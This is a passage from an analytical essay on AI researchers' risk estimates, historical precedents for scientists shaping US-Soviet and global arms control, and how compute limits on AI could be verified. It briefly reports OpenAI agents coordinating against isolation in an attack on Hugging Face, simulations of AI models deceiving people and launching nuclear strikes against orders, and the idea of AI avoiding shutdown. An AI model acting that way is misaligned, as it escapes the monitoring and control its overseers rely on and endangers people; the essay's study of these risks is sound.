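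Field's survey suggests that missing data doesn't explain all of the disagreement. He found that experts clustered into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent people may be unable to control. Only 21% of his respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would be useful to systems with very different goals. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) concludes that most researchers haven't studied the question. That may be true of many of them, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read the literature, so familiarity could be a result of concern as well as a cause.

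### What researchers want done

Respondents in the 2024 AI Impacts round were split almost evenly on what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about the future. 34% chose faster progress, 29% the current speed, and 34% slower progress. Support for "much slower" had grown, but only from 5% to 9%. Agreement was clearest on a measure that costs a government little and limits nobody, with 72% wanting more research on AI safety.

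Opinion may have shifted since December 2024. Nearly 40% of the researchers in the Cybernews poll wanted to slow the most advanced systems, and *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two figures may come from the same poll, with the second also counting those who would stop altogether. A quick poll of 103 people can't show how much the profession's views have changed.

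People who agree that the danger is serious still recommend different responses. Field asked his respondents when humanity should build AI that matches people across the board, and the answers he offered ranged from "never" to "as fast as possible", according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The 25 researchers interviewed in 2025 suggested various remedies, and some explained how a remedy might make things worse. Irving, despite his 50% estimate, thinks the companies exaggerate how much they need each other's agreement before they can stop, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Amodei, by contrast, has built two of his three steps around coordination.

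### What a signature shows

An open letter counts only the people who agreed to sign, and nobody knows how many declined, whereas a survey also counts people who disagree. People who choose to sign a warning aren't typical, and neither are people who choose to attend an event on AI risk. When the organisers of one such public event at Harvard asked their audience an adapted version of the AI Impacts question beforehand, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023.

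The best-known warning is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. It calls on the world to treat the risk of human extinction from AI as a priority comparable to pandemics and nuclear war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that the warning deserves attention because so many leading experts signed it, many of them independent of industry. That is a fair inference, since the signatures are good evidence that the concern is respectable and not just a sales pitch. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed and then carried on building more powerful systems, and a government could likewise sign without changing what it does.

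In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence, a much larger demand. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. That range of signatories is politically impressive but adds nothing to the scientific evidence. The heads of those three companies did not sign.

The September 2026 paper on automated research again has people from AI companies among its 22 authors, who include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. It took softer language to get them to agree. Chan and colleagues call the evidence for an intelligence explosion "preliminary", and they say policymakers "should consider" most of their specific proposals. These include pacing automated research, preparing tools to verify future agreements, negotiating international limits on destabilising development, and deciding whether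 and how to deter another country from scaling up its own automated research. Both supporters of a treaty and people who want to win a race could find proposals they agree with.

This is still the most useful of the three documents for arms control, because it specifies what governments should try to measure. Two authors also hold senior positions at companies that would bear the cost. But no author lists a Chinese affiliation. Seven of the 25 people who wrote the *Science* paper contributed to this document, but none of the four from Chinese institutions did. The authors thank a colleague for a Chinese translation, but a Chinese official may read that translation as advice from the other side.

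Interviews with company insiders have similar limits. The non-profit Palisade Research filmed 22 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and has released 12 of the interviews. It found the participants through its own contacts and admits that members of safety teams are over-represented. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her salary.

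### Reports written for governments

Governments can avoid some of these problems by commissioning an assessment. The main one is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed under Bengio's chairmanship, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to an advisory panel. The panel comments on drafts, but the writers decide the content and make no policy recommendations. Governments have far less control over this report than over the UN's climate reports, whose summaries they approve line by line. The AI report is therefore quicker to write and harder to weaken, but nominating a panel member doesn't mean that a government has accepted its findings.

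The paper reports that experts disagree on the scale and timing of advances in specialised domains, and that researchers disagree about how unpredictable sudden jumps in ability really are. This matters to negotiators because a limit tied to a particular ability depends on having some warning before that ability arrives.

Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Zeng Yi, three of the best-known Chinese scientists concerned with AI safety, contributed to the 2026 edition. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the most prominent sceptics, also contributed. The report is therefore probably the best statement of what a broad range of experts can accept. But the United States, one of the two governments that any agreement would have to bind, declined to back it after backing the first edition.

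The UN General Assembly created its own panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly summary of existing research, which must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. In February 2026, 117 countries approved the list of members, and the United States voted against it. The panel has broader political support than Bengio's report, but its mandate covers only non-military uses of AI. It can describe how people might lose control of a civilian system, but not the military programmes that the two rivals fear most in each other.

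### The dissenters

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the most developed alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They distinguish three stages, in which researchers invent AI methods, developers build useful products, and people and institutions adopt those products. They argue that adoption takes decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so society will have time to adapt. They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a very capable AI system may be unable to do much harm if people limit its access, monitor it and keep ways to shut it off, as they do with other hazardous machinery.

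Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of the chance of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy, because they rest on neither past cases nor a tested theory. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raised a similar objection, telling Scripps News that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend making society more resilient, and they oppose restricting who can have powerful AI because that would concentrate it in a few hands. LeCun is doubtful for a different reason. He argues that large language models, the technology behind today's leading systems, can't lead to human-level intelligence, and that people will be able to build safe objectives into whatever eventually does.

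Events in 2026 have made parts of this case harder to defend. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May. The share of the company's research and development work that AI did with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect slow change in hospitals and courts, but a much weaker reason to expect it at a company that uses its own product to build the next version and needs nobody else's permission. The attack on Hugging Face, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated when they were supposed to work in isolation, also showed that a leading developer can fail at the ordinary monitoring that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

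The dissenters can still reply that better containment might well have prevented the attack, and that an AI's success on tests often fails to make people more productive, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Chan and colleagues also accept that even a superhuman AI might take years to transform the world, since it would have to wait for experiments, materials and regulators. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether a very fast change inside the laboratories would stay there long enough for everyone else to respond.

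The sceptics could still support some agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor favour reporting incidents and making companies more transparent. They could support the channel that Lonergan discusses while objecting strongly to the MIRI draft.

### Researchers in China

Much less is known about what Chinese researchers think. AI Impacts recruits survey respondents from international venues where many of them publish, but its headline results don't separate their answers. The clearest evidence is their published work. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that follows the subject, found in 2025 that Chinese groups were publishing about 26 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety, up from about 11 a year earlier. That suggests a growing community that could help design tests and monitoring tools. But the number of papers doesn't show how likely these researchers think a catastrophe is, because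 a scientist may work on making chatbots refuse dangerous requests without thinking much about extinction.

Several senior figures have gone further. Zhang and Zeng signed the 2023 extinction statement, and Zhang is also a signatory from the International Dialogues. These figures know the Western warnings well and chose to endorse them, but they are a small group, and their views may not represent those of thousands of Chinese engineers.

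Experts who agree on the science may also disagree on the remedy for political reasons. When American company leaders urged a slowdown in September 2026, China called it a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Amodei's plan would keep advanced chips out of China, so the suspicion isn't surprising. A Chinese scientist could share Hinton's estimate of the danger and still think this remedy was meant to keep China behind.

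### How much agreement a limit needs

Most researchers accept that an extreme risk from AI exists, but they disagree about how large it is and whether AI systems or the people using them are the greater danger. They also split three ways on how fast AI should advance. This level of agreement is enough to support an incident hotline between states, but a limit on AI development requires more.

A limit doesn't require experts to agree on one estimate of the risk, since the decision depends only on what leaders believe. In the worked example, which uses invented payoffs, a leader would consider restraint if he thought racing alone added more than two percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. The median answer in the AI Impacts survey was 10%, but it can't be compared directly with that threshold because AI Impacts asked about the total risk from future AI. A leader deciding whether to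 sign needs to know how much of that risk an agreement would remove.

Suppose the payoffs are the same and he believes the risk is 10% if his country races alone and 9% if both countries hold back, perhaps because somebody else will build the dangerous system anyway. Racing alone is then worth -5 to him and mutual restraint -6, so he races, even though he fully accepts Hinton's figure. If he thinks mutual restraint would cut the risk to 5%, it is worth -2, and he has a reason to negotiate. Williams's 70% is partly useful here because it assumes that nobody regulates or slows down, but he would also have to estimate the risk if they did. Surveys could collect both estimates, preferably from American and Chinese researchers separately.

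A recent survey suggests that concern about an AI-caused catastrophe has spread well beyond computer scientists, including to some of the people who advise American leaders. The Institute for Security and Technology, with support from the Future of Life Institute, surveyed 111 national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired senior officers (Mauro, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that a majority put the risk of such a catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global leadership. Some of that majority might still want to continue, since it includes people who put the risk at that level rather than above it.

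Disagreement about how a catastrophe would happen matters because governments with different fears would want different exemptions from an agreement. Two governments could accept the same ceiling on training runs, one because it fears terrorists with a virus and the other because it fears losing control of an AI system. A government that worries mainly about terrorists will want to restrict private companies and open publication, but will see little need to restrict its own well-guarded laboratories. Only a government that thinks its own scientists could lose control has a reason to accept limits on those laboratories, which are the ones its rival most wants to inspect.

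## Whether agreement among scientists has moved rival states before

Even if AI researchers agreed on the size of the danger and on a remedy, the American and Chinese governments might still ignore them. Since 1945 scientists have urged rival states to limit nuclear weapons, ozone-depleting chemicals and greenhouse gas emissions. The results range from a treaty that every country has joined to a plan that no country signed.

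### How experts could change what states want

The best-known theory of how agreement among scientists influences states comes from Peter Haas's *Introduction* (1992), which opened a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Haas attributes this influence to epistemic communities, networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. He thinks members of such a community would withdraw from the debate if new findings undermined their causal beliefs. Lobbyists may share a goal without agreeing on causes, and will keep arguing for it whatever the evidence.

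AI researchers in general are a profession rather than an epistemic community by this definition, because they disagree about how a catastrophe would happen and what to do about it. The Chinese and Western scientists who meet in the International Dialogues on AI Safety come closer to being one.

Haas's mechanism runs roughly as follows:

1. A crisis or a new technology leaves leaders unsure what will happen, and sometimes unsure what is in their own interest.
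2. They turn to experts, who explain causes and effects and narrow the range of policies under discussion.
3. The ideas reach other states, through the experts' contacts abroad or because one government influences another.
4. Experts take posts in ministries and international bodies, so the policy outlasts the crisis.

Haas accepts that the distribution of power between states limits what experts can achieve. He also notes that politics tends to decide the outcome when experts split into factions, and that early studies found governments no more willing to give up autonomy over technical questions than over security.

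He writes that leaders need experts to explain how physical or social processes work and what different actions would lead to, not to guess the probability of particular events. This is awkward for AI, because estimates of the chance of extinction are such guesses. A leader weighing a treaty needs some idea of the size of the risk, but may be more likely to form one from a convincing account of how a system would escape control than from the median answer to a survey.

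The theory is also less well supported than its fame suggests. Most of the research consists of single-case studies focused narrowly on groups of scientists, according to *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013). A scholar who studies one case will probably pick one in which scientists mattered, so this literature may well exaggerate scientists' influence. The five cases below can't settle the question either, but in at least two of them the scientists got little of what they asked for.

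### The Baruch Plan, 1946

Physicists began warning of a nuclear arms race before anyone had tested a bomb. In 1944 Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to open talks with the Soviet Union on international control. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Churchill replied that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. After Hiroshima, politicians found scientists much harder to dismiss. The scientists formed pressure groups, lobbied in Washington and became celebrities. They broadly agreed that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for long, and that only international control would prevent a race.

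In early 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal asked consultants for a plan. Robert Oppenheimer taught the others how atomic energy worked and wrote much of the report. The consultants assumed that inspections would not be enough, so they proposed a UN authority that would own the raw materials for atomic fuel and run every activity that could lead to a weapon. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would have a large head start if the scheme collapsed. Even the MIRI draft is less radical in this respect, since it lets owners keep their chips.

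President Truman then sent Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan at the UN, and let him rewrite it. Baruch told the delegates in June that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original report had relied on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Baruch's version would have punished violators swiftly, removed the Security Council veto in atomic matters, and made a survey of Soviet resources the first step. The Soviet Union proposed instead to ban atomic weapons, destroy them within three months and keep the veto. In December ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan, but it failed because the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

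Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than it needed. Relations had been getting worse since 1945, and by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. News of Soviet atomic spies in February 1946 had turned Americans against sharing anything. The order of the steps also favored the Americans, because Moscow would have had to reveal its resources while they still had their bombs and could walk away.

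The scientists also made mistakes. Their report relied partly on "denaturing", adding an isotope to reactor fuel to make it hard to use in a bomb. Other scientists criticized the idea soon after the report came out, and they turned out to be right.

The question that probably mattered most to Truman was how long the American monopoly on the atomic bomb would last, and he believed General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, over the scientists, who were right. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science officials, had advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Groves usually said 20 years, and he could silence critics by pointing out that they hadn't seen the secret information. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. A president who expects a long monopoly has little reason to give it up. An American president today could have similar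 trouble judging how long the country's lead in AI will last, because the companies hold much of the evidence.

In this case Haas's mechanism worked only in part. Scientists persuaded part of one government and drafted the basis of its official policy, but the Soviet government never adopted their ideas. Stalin seems to have decided atomic diplomacy largely by himself, and no Soviet scientist had helped to write the plan.

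### The test-ban talks, 1958 to 1963

Soviet scientists did take part in the next attempt. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests, which put pressure on the United States to do the same. According to the National Security Archive, Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed with Khrushchev to let scientists study how to monitor a ban. This Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. The Soviet bloc sent four delegations and the West sent one, though Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, describes the conference as in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West.

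The experts agreed that about 170 land stations and ten ships worldwide could monitor a nuclear test ban. The next day, Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend its tests from the end of October and invited the Soviet Union to negotiate. Time reported that he had previously insisted on discussing a ban only as part of a wider disarmament package. The Harvard Crimson (1959) reported that the Soviet Union also changed its position and accepted control stations on its territory, which it had refused until then.

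This happened remarkably quickly and fits the theory that agreement among scientists can move rival states, but new measurements then put the experts' findings in dispute. Only one underground test had taken place before the conference, so the experts had very little seismic evidence to work from. In October 1958 the United States carried out four more, and the first seismic waves were weaker than expected, which made small explosions harder to tell from earthquakes. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, James Fisk, who had led the American experts in Geneva, told officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than the old. The White House announced in January 1959 that they invalidated the experts' findings. Soviet negotiators called this an attempt to sabotage the talks and refused to study the data until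 December. Meanwhile, researchers at RAND published a report describing a way to conceal underground explosions, cited in Physics Today's *Science and politics in early nuclear test ban negotiations*.

Fisk acted as a scientist should. But the two governments had started to build a treaty on the experts' report, and when one side revised it alone, the other could not easily tell whether the science had improved or that side had changed its mind about the treaty. The suspicion had some basis, since American officials at the same meeting discussed which reason for breaking off the talks would look best to the public.

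A limit on AI would run into this problem more often, because better training methods would require repeated revisions. American scientists might propose lowering the limit in good faith, and China might see the proposal as an attempt to stop it from catching up. Each side would find a revision easier to trust if its own scientists had helped run the tests.

American physicists were also divided. According to Physics Today (1998), an influential minority around Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence wanted testing to continue, while Eisenhower's Science Advisory Committee recommended a ban. The American scientists chosen for Geneva came from both sides and included Lawrence. The committee favored a ban partly for military reasons, since it thought the United States was ahead and a halt would preserve its lead. Because both camps could claim to be protecting the country, Eisenhower was free to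 choose between them.

By early 1963 the argument had narrowed to how many times a year inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Daley recounts that Khrushchev had proposed three inspections and Washington was asking for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a seismologist.

Science couldn't settle the matter. Suppose, for example, that instruments record 50 tremors a year that scientists can't explain, that some of these are secret nuclear tests, and that inspectors choose which to visit at random.

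| Secret tests among the 50 tremors | Chance that three inspections catch at least one | Chance that seven do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 14% |
| 10 | 50% | 81% |

Real inspectors would do better than this because they would pick the most suspicious tremors. Experts can calculate such odds and estimate how many tests a cheating state would need. But a government has to decide whether a 50% chance of exposure would deter a rival, and whether four more visits are worth the extra risk of espionage.

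A misunderstanding made the gap harder to close. That spring, Khrushchev told the American editor Norman Cousins that he had offered three because he believed the Americans had privately indicated they would accept three. He apparently got this impression in part from a conversation between Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, and a Soviet scientist. Informal talks between experts can spread ideas between rival states, but they can also mislead one side about what the other will sign.

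In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled for a treaty that still allowed underground nuclear tests, the only kind that would have required inspectors. Voters were afraid of fallout, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev. The treaty also let both sides keep developing weapons through underground tests, and nuclear testing continued at roughly one explosion a week for 30 years. Scientists had helped to end a real danger to health but had hardly slowed the arms race.

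### Pugwash and missile defence

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 did limit what the superpowers could build. It is also better evidence that an idea can spread from one rival state to the other.

Around 1960, American scientists and strategists worked out that systems for shooting down incoming missiles could be dangerous, even though they look purely defensive. A state might be tempted to strike first if it could stop its rival's weakened retaliation, and the rival would build more missiles to get through. Some of the scientists and strategists took this argument to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs had been meeting privately since 1957. Most of the Soviet participants at a 1964 meeting in India were unconvinced. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, also failed to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who thought it plainly moral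 for a country to defend itself. But in 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that allowed each side only two defended sites, with 100 interceptors at each.

In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) credits an American epistemic community with a key role in creating the international understanding behind nuclear arms control. This community was a collection of factions with some common ground against their rivals. That is encouraging for AI researchers, who may not need to agree on everything if enough of them can agree on one limit.

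In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista gives much of the credit for Soviet moves toward arms control to Soviet scientists who had met Americans and took the case to their own leaders. Few people in the Soviet system could reach the top leaders, he argues, but a leader who accepted an argument could change policy quickly. China may be similar. Zheng Nanning's briefing to the Politburo could matter more than hundreds of signatures if it changed Xi's views, though outsiders don't know whether it did.

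Money and engineering also gave the Soviet Union reasons to limit missile defences. Its defences around Moscow could not have stopped a large attack. After the US Senate narrowly let an American system go ahead in 1969, the Soviet Union faced an expensive race against a richer rival. Neither country could escape its vulnerability to the other's missiles. *The Path to AI Arms Control* attributes the treaty to a shared interest in avoiding "crisis instability", the predicament of Schelling's householder and burglar. Kissinger and Allison don't credit scientists with it. But somebody had to work out that defences could cause such instability and explain it to people who thought the opposite. The Soviet Union could have responded to the American programme by building more defences, and the scientists' argument gave it a reason not to.

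The process took eight years from the meeting in India, which is longer than many AI researchers think they have. The idea also lost support later, and the United States left the treaty in 2002 under a president who wanted missile defences.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it would destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their production and use of CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists were still arguing about the cause of the Antarctic hole, and the evidence that chlorine was responsible became conclusive only over the following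 months.

So governments can act before scientists agree, at least when acting costs little. A US government analysis found that cutting CFCs would be worth far more to the United States than it cost, even if no other country joined in. In the terms of the worked example, restraint was the better choice whatever the others did. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready within about five years if there was a market for them. American companies also preferred a worldwide rule to a national one that didn't bind their foreign competitors.

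The Montreal Protocol's design also helped. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a special clause let the Soviet Union finish factories already in its five-year plan. In 1990 the parties set up a fund to help poorer countries switch, and China and India then joined. The parties could also tighten existing limits as the science improved, without ratifying a new treaty each time. Rich countries had first promised to halve CFCs, but by 1992 they had promised to end production by 1996. An agreement that limited AI computation to a set number of FLOP would need a similar procedure for changing the limit.

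Cheating on the Montreal Protocol has also been fairly easy to detect because banned gases can be measured in the air, where a secret AI training run would leave no comparable trace. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted.

The larger difficulty is that AI has no obvious substitute. A refrigerator works well with another gas, but a government that wants the most capable AI has no alternative. The closest thing to a substitute would be a safer way to build equally useful systems, which is one reason to take seriously the research on safe design that the IDAIS scientists called for in Shanghai.

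### Climate change

Climate scientists agree far more thoroughly than AI researchers do. Reviews of the literature find that at least 97% of papers that take a position say humans are warming the planet. Governments have also had a standing scientific panel, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), since 1988, and many people see it as a model for AI.

Scientific agreement on climate change has led to only weak limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets only for industrialised countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada later withdrew. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States has left that agreement twice. The world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990.

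Public doubt about climate science explains some of the failure to cut emissions, especially in the United States, where companies paid to spread that doubt. But governments that fully accept the science have missed their targets too. A country that cuts emissions pays for the cuts immediately, while the benefits are spread across the world and over decades. Poor verification can't be the main reason, since outsiders can estimate a country's fossil-fuel emissions fairly well from the fuel it burns.

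In November 2014, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced American and Chinese climate targets together, which helped make the Paris Agreement possible. Xi also had a domestic reason to act, because air pollution was making Chinese cities miserable. Neither leader could enforce the other's promises. Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" would work in much the same way and could be just as fragile.

Climate change may be too pessimistic a comparison for AI, because climate damage builds up slowly, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill the leaders who chose to race. But leaders who see AI mainly as a source of growth and military strength will find it about as hard to limit as coal.

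### Leaders who already know what they want

A sceptic could say that in all five cases leaders decided what they wanted and then found scientists to justify it. Haas takes this objection seriously and cites political research which presumes that leaders defer to technical advice only when it serves their existing aims or helps them widen their coalition. He adds that a leader can blame the experts if the policy goes wrong.

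Much of the history suggests that scientific agreement alone does not move rival states. Truman chose a negotiator who suited Congress over the scientists who understood the bomb. Eisenhower's advisers recommended a test ban that they expected would preserve an American lead. Governments have praised the IPCC's reports for decades, but their countries still burn coal.

Experts have several times seemed to move a government away from a position it had already taken, which suggests that the objection is not the whole truth. Eisenhower called the Geneva conference under political pressure, and after seven weeks of scientific talks he suspended tests and dropped his demand for a wider package. Kosygin's government came to accept an argument that he had rejected when he met McNamara. The Reagan administration disliked regulation, and some of its officials fought the ozone treaty, but it later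 pressed other countries for deep cuts. Each of these reversals has another possible explanation, and in each the leader could change his mind without serious risk.

Political need also explains the timing of an agreement better than its contents. Political need might have produced some treaty in 1972, but it doesn't explain why the superpowers put their tightest limits on defensive weapons, which most people would have thought harmless. Leaders probably decide for themselves when to listen to experts, who then have more influence over what the leaders sign.

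American presidents will quote whichever scientist supports their existing policy, citing Geoffrey Hinton to argue for a deal with China or Yann LeCun to argue against one. Researchers have little influence over who is president, but they can have a specific, workable limit on AI ready for when a leader wants one.

### Building the instruments in advance

Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that AI researchers should also take a leading role in developing ways to verify agreements on military AI, as nuclear scientists did for nuclear weapons. Their best example comes from the INF Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, although the two looked the same from outside. Experts developed a detector that could tell them apart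 by measuring neutrons from their warheads, without disrupting operations much.

Fujimoto and Benz say AI has nothing like this detector. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other trained experts can check. Researchers who try to read the inner workings of an AI model can't yet produce evidence that all their colleagues would accept. Fujimoto and Benz therefore propose studying whether the compute behind a military AI system predicts how dangerous it is. They suspect the link is stronger for military AI than for AI in general. If they are right, states might limit military compute and leave civilian work alone. However, military and civilian AI use the same kinds of chip and often the same models, and Fujimoto and Benz concede that the two uses are hard to separate.

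They also suggest that AI models could join the expert communities that manage arms control. This seems premature, since they have just described simulations in which AI models deceived people and launched nuclear strikes against orders.

The historical record supports the call for better instruments but doesn't suggest that they will bring about an agreement. Reagan and Gorbachev decided to give up the SS-20 and its American counterparts before inspectors used the neutron detector. After the quarrel over the 1958 data, the United States funded a large programme of seismic research, and seismologists became far better at telling explosions from earthquakes. But the superpowers kept testing until the Cold War was ending. A comprehensive test ban opened for signature only in 1996 and has never come into force.

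Fujimoto and Benz accept that it may be too early for AI arms control and suggest confidence-building measures in the meantime. The best reason to start work on the tools now is that leaders can change their minds suddenly, as they did in 1958, when the experts had data from only one underground explosion.

### What separates success from failure

| Case | What scientists agreed on | Who listened | What states signed | What else explains the result |
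|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The American monopoly wouldn't last, and only international control would prevent a race | Part of the US government, briefly | Nothing | Mistrust, spying, and first steps that favoured the United States |
| Test ban, 1958–63 | A network of stations could monitor a ban, until new data reopened the question | Both governments | A ban on all but underground tests | Fear of fallout, the Cuban crisis, and freedom to test underground |
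| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences would speed up the arms race and make a first strike more tempting | American officials, then Soviet leaders | A limit of two defended sites each | Cost, poor performance and mutual vulnerability |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | CFCs threatened the ozone layer, though the cause of the Antarctic hole was still in dispute | The US government early on, and eventually every government | Binding cuts, later a phase-out | Substitutes, trade restrictions and aid |
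| Climate change, since 1988 | Humans are warming the planet | Nearly every government, at least in words | Limited binding targets, then voluntary ones | High costs at home and benefits that go mostly to others |

The strength of scientific agreement doesn't predict how strict the resulting limits will be. Scientists agree most about climate change, but the limits on emissions are weak. Governments accepted strong limits on CFCs in 1987, while scientists were still arguing about the chemicals' effects.

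How much states had to give up is a much better guide to whether they reached agreements than whether scientists agreed. Lamberth and Scharre reached a similar conclusion about military value. States could give up CFCs because they had a substitute, and missile defences because these didn't work very well. When rivals were limiting weapons, it also mattered whether they could check compliance. Satellites could detect a missile-defence site, and air samples could reveal a nuclear test in the atmosphere. The Baruch Plan and a ban on underground tests would both have required foreign inspectors inside the Soviet Union, and neither came about. The superpowers did accept such inspectors under the INF Treaty, but only after Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy.

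Frontier AI looks more like the failures on both counts. The ABM Treaty is the most hopeful precedent, because scientists persuaded leaders that a weapon that seemed to protect them would make them less safe. AI researchers would have to make a similar argument about a particular capability, then find a way to monitor that capability that both governments could tolerate.

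## Whether limits on AI could be checked

Nobody knows how to monitor an AI system's abilities from another country, so most proposals call for monitoring the computing power that goes into it. Kissinger and Allison object that advances in AI happen in people's minds and in laboratories, where a rival has little to count. Supporters of monitoring usually reply that inspectors can count chips, and that an idea for a better AI system has little effect until somebody runs it on a large number of them.

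### Why most proposals count chips

AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. Only compute is a physical asset, as Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report. Counting electricity or algorithms instead would work less well, according to Baker, Kulp and colleagues in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper from the think tank RAND, because electricity has too many other uses and stored algorithms take up too little space.

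Cutting-edge AI chips also come from fewer than 20 factories, according to Scher and Thiergart (2024) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an overview for MIRI. Barnett (2026), who also works at MIRI, writes in *The Closing Window* that those factories depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits, and that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power.

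Some arithmetic shows how big a frontier training run is. The largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Suppose that a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and that training uses 40% of that capacity, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The run then needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds.

To finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, a developer would need about 29,000 chips. If each chip and its supporting equipment draw 1.4 kilowatts, the site needs about 40 megawatts, more than the average demand of 30,000 American homes. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft, would need only about 290 chips and 0.4 megawatts to finish in the same time, which a large office building could supply.

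Even the bigger site might be hard to find from space. Satellites can photograph a data centre under construction, but analysts probably can't tell from the pictures whether it will hold AI chips, and may struggle to distinguish it from other industrial buildings. The world has tens of thousands of data centres. Scher and Thiergart think a search for secret ones might work if inspectors only needed to find sites with more than 50,000 AI chips, well above the 29,000 in this example, but they would rather track the chips from the factory.

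### What inspectors would have to establish

An inspector can't verify a claim as broad as "no dangerous AI", so inspections need narrower claims. Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification equipment, gives examples in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. A state might claim that certain chips are only running finished models, that the model in use passed agreed tests, or that a training run is using agreed code and data.

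Baker and colleagues reduce the problem to four claims:

1. The state's declared uses of compute happened as it describes them.
2. Those uses comply with the rules.
3. The data centres that inspectors know about did no large amount of other work.
4. The state has no hidden data centres or large hidden collections of chips.

A state that wanted to cheat would target whichever claim the inspectors checked worst, so excellent checks on three of the claims would be of little use if the checks on the fourth were weak. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle cover all four claims, so that the scheme would still work if one layer failed.

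Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, use a simpler division in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Safe AI Forum, November 2026). They distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Most mechanisms in the other reports roughly fit these categories, if oversight means people watching and asking questions, proof means evidence that a computation can confirm, and infrastructure means equipment in or around the chips. The times in the table are mostly Scher and Thiergart's estimates from 2024.

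| Mechanism | What it would check | Time to prepare | What it could miss |
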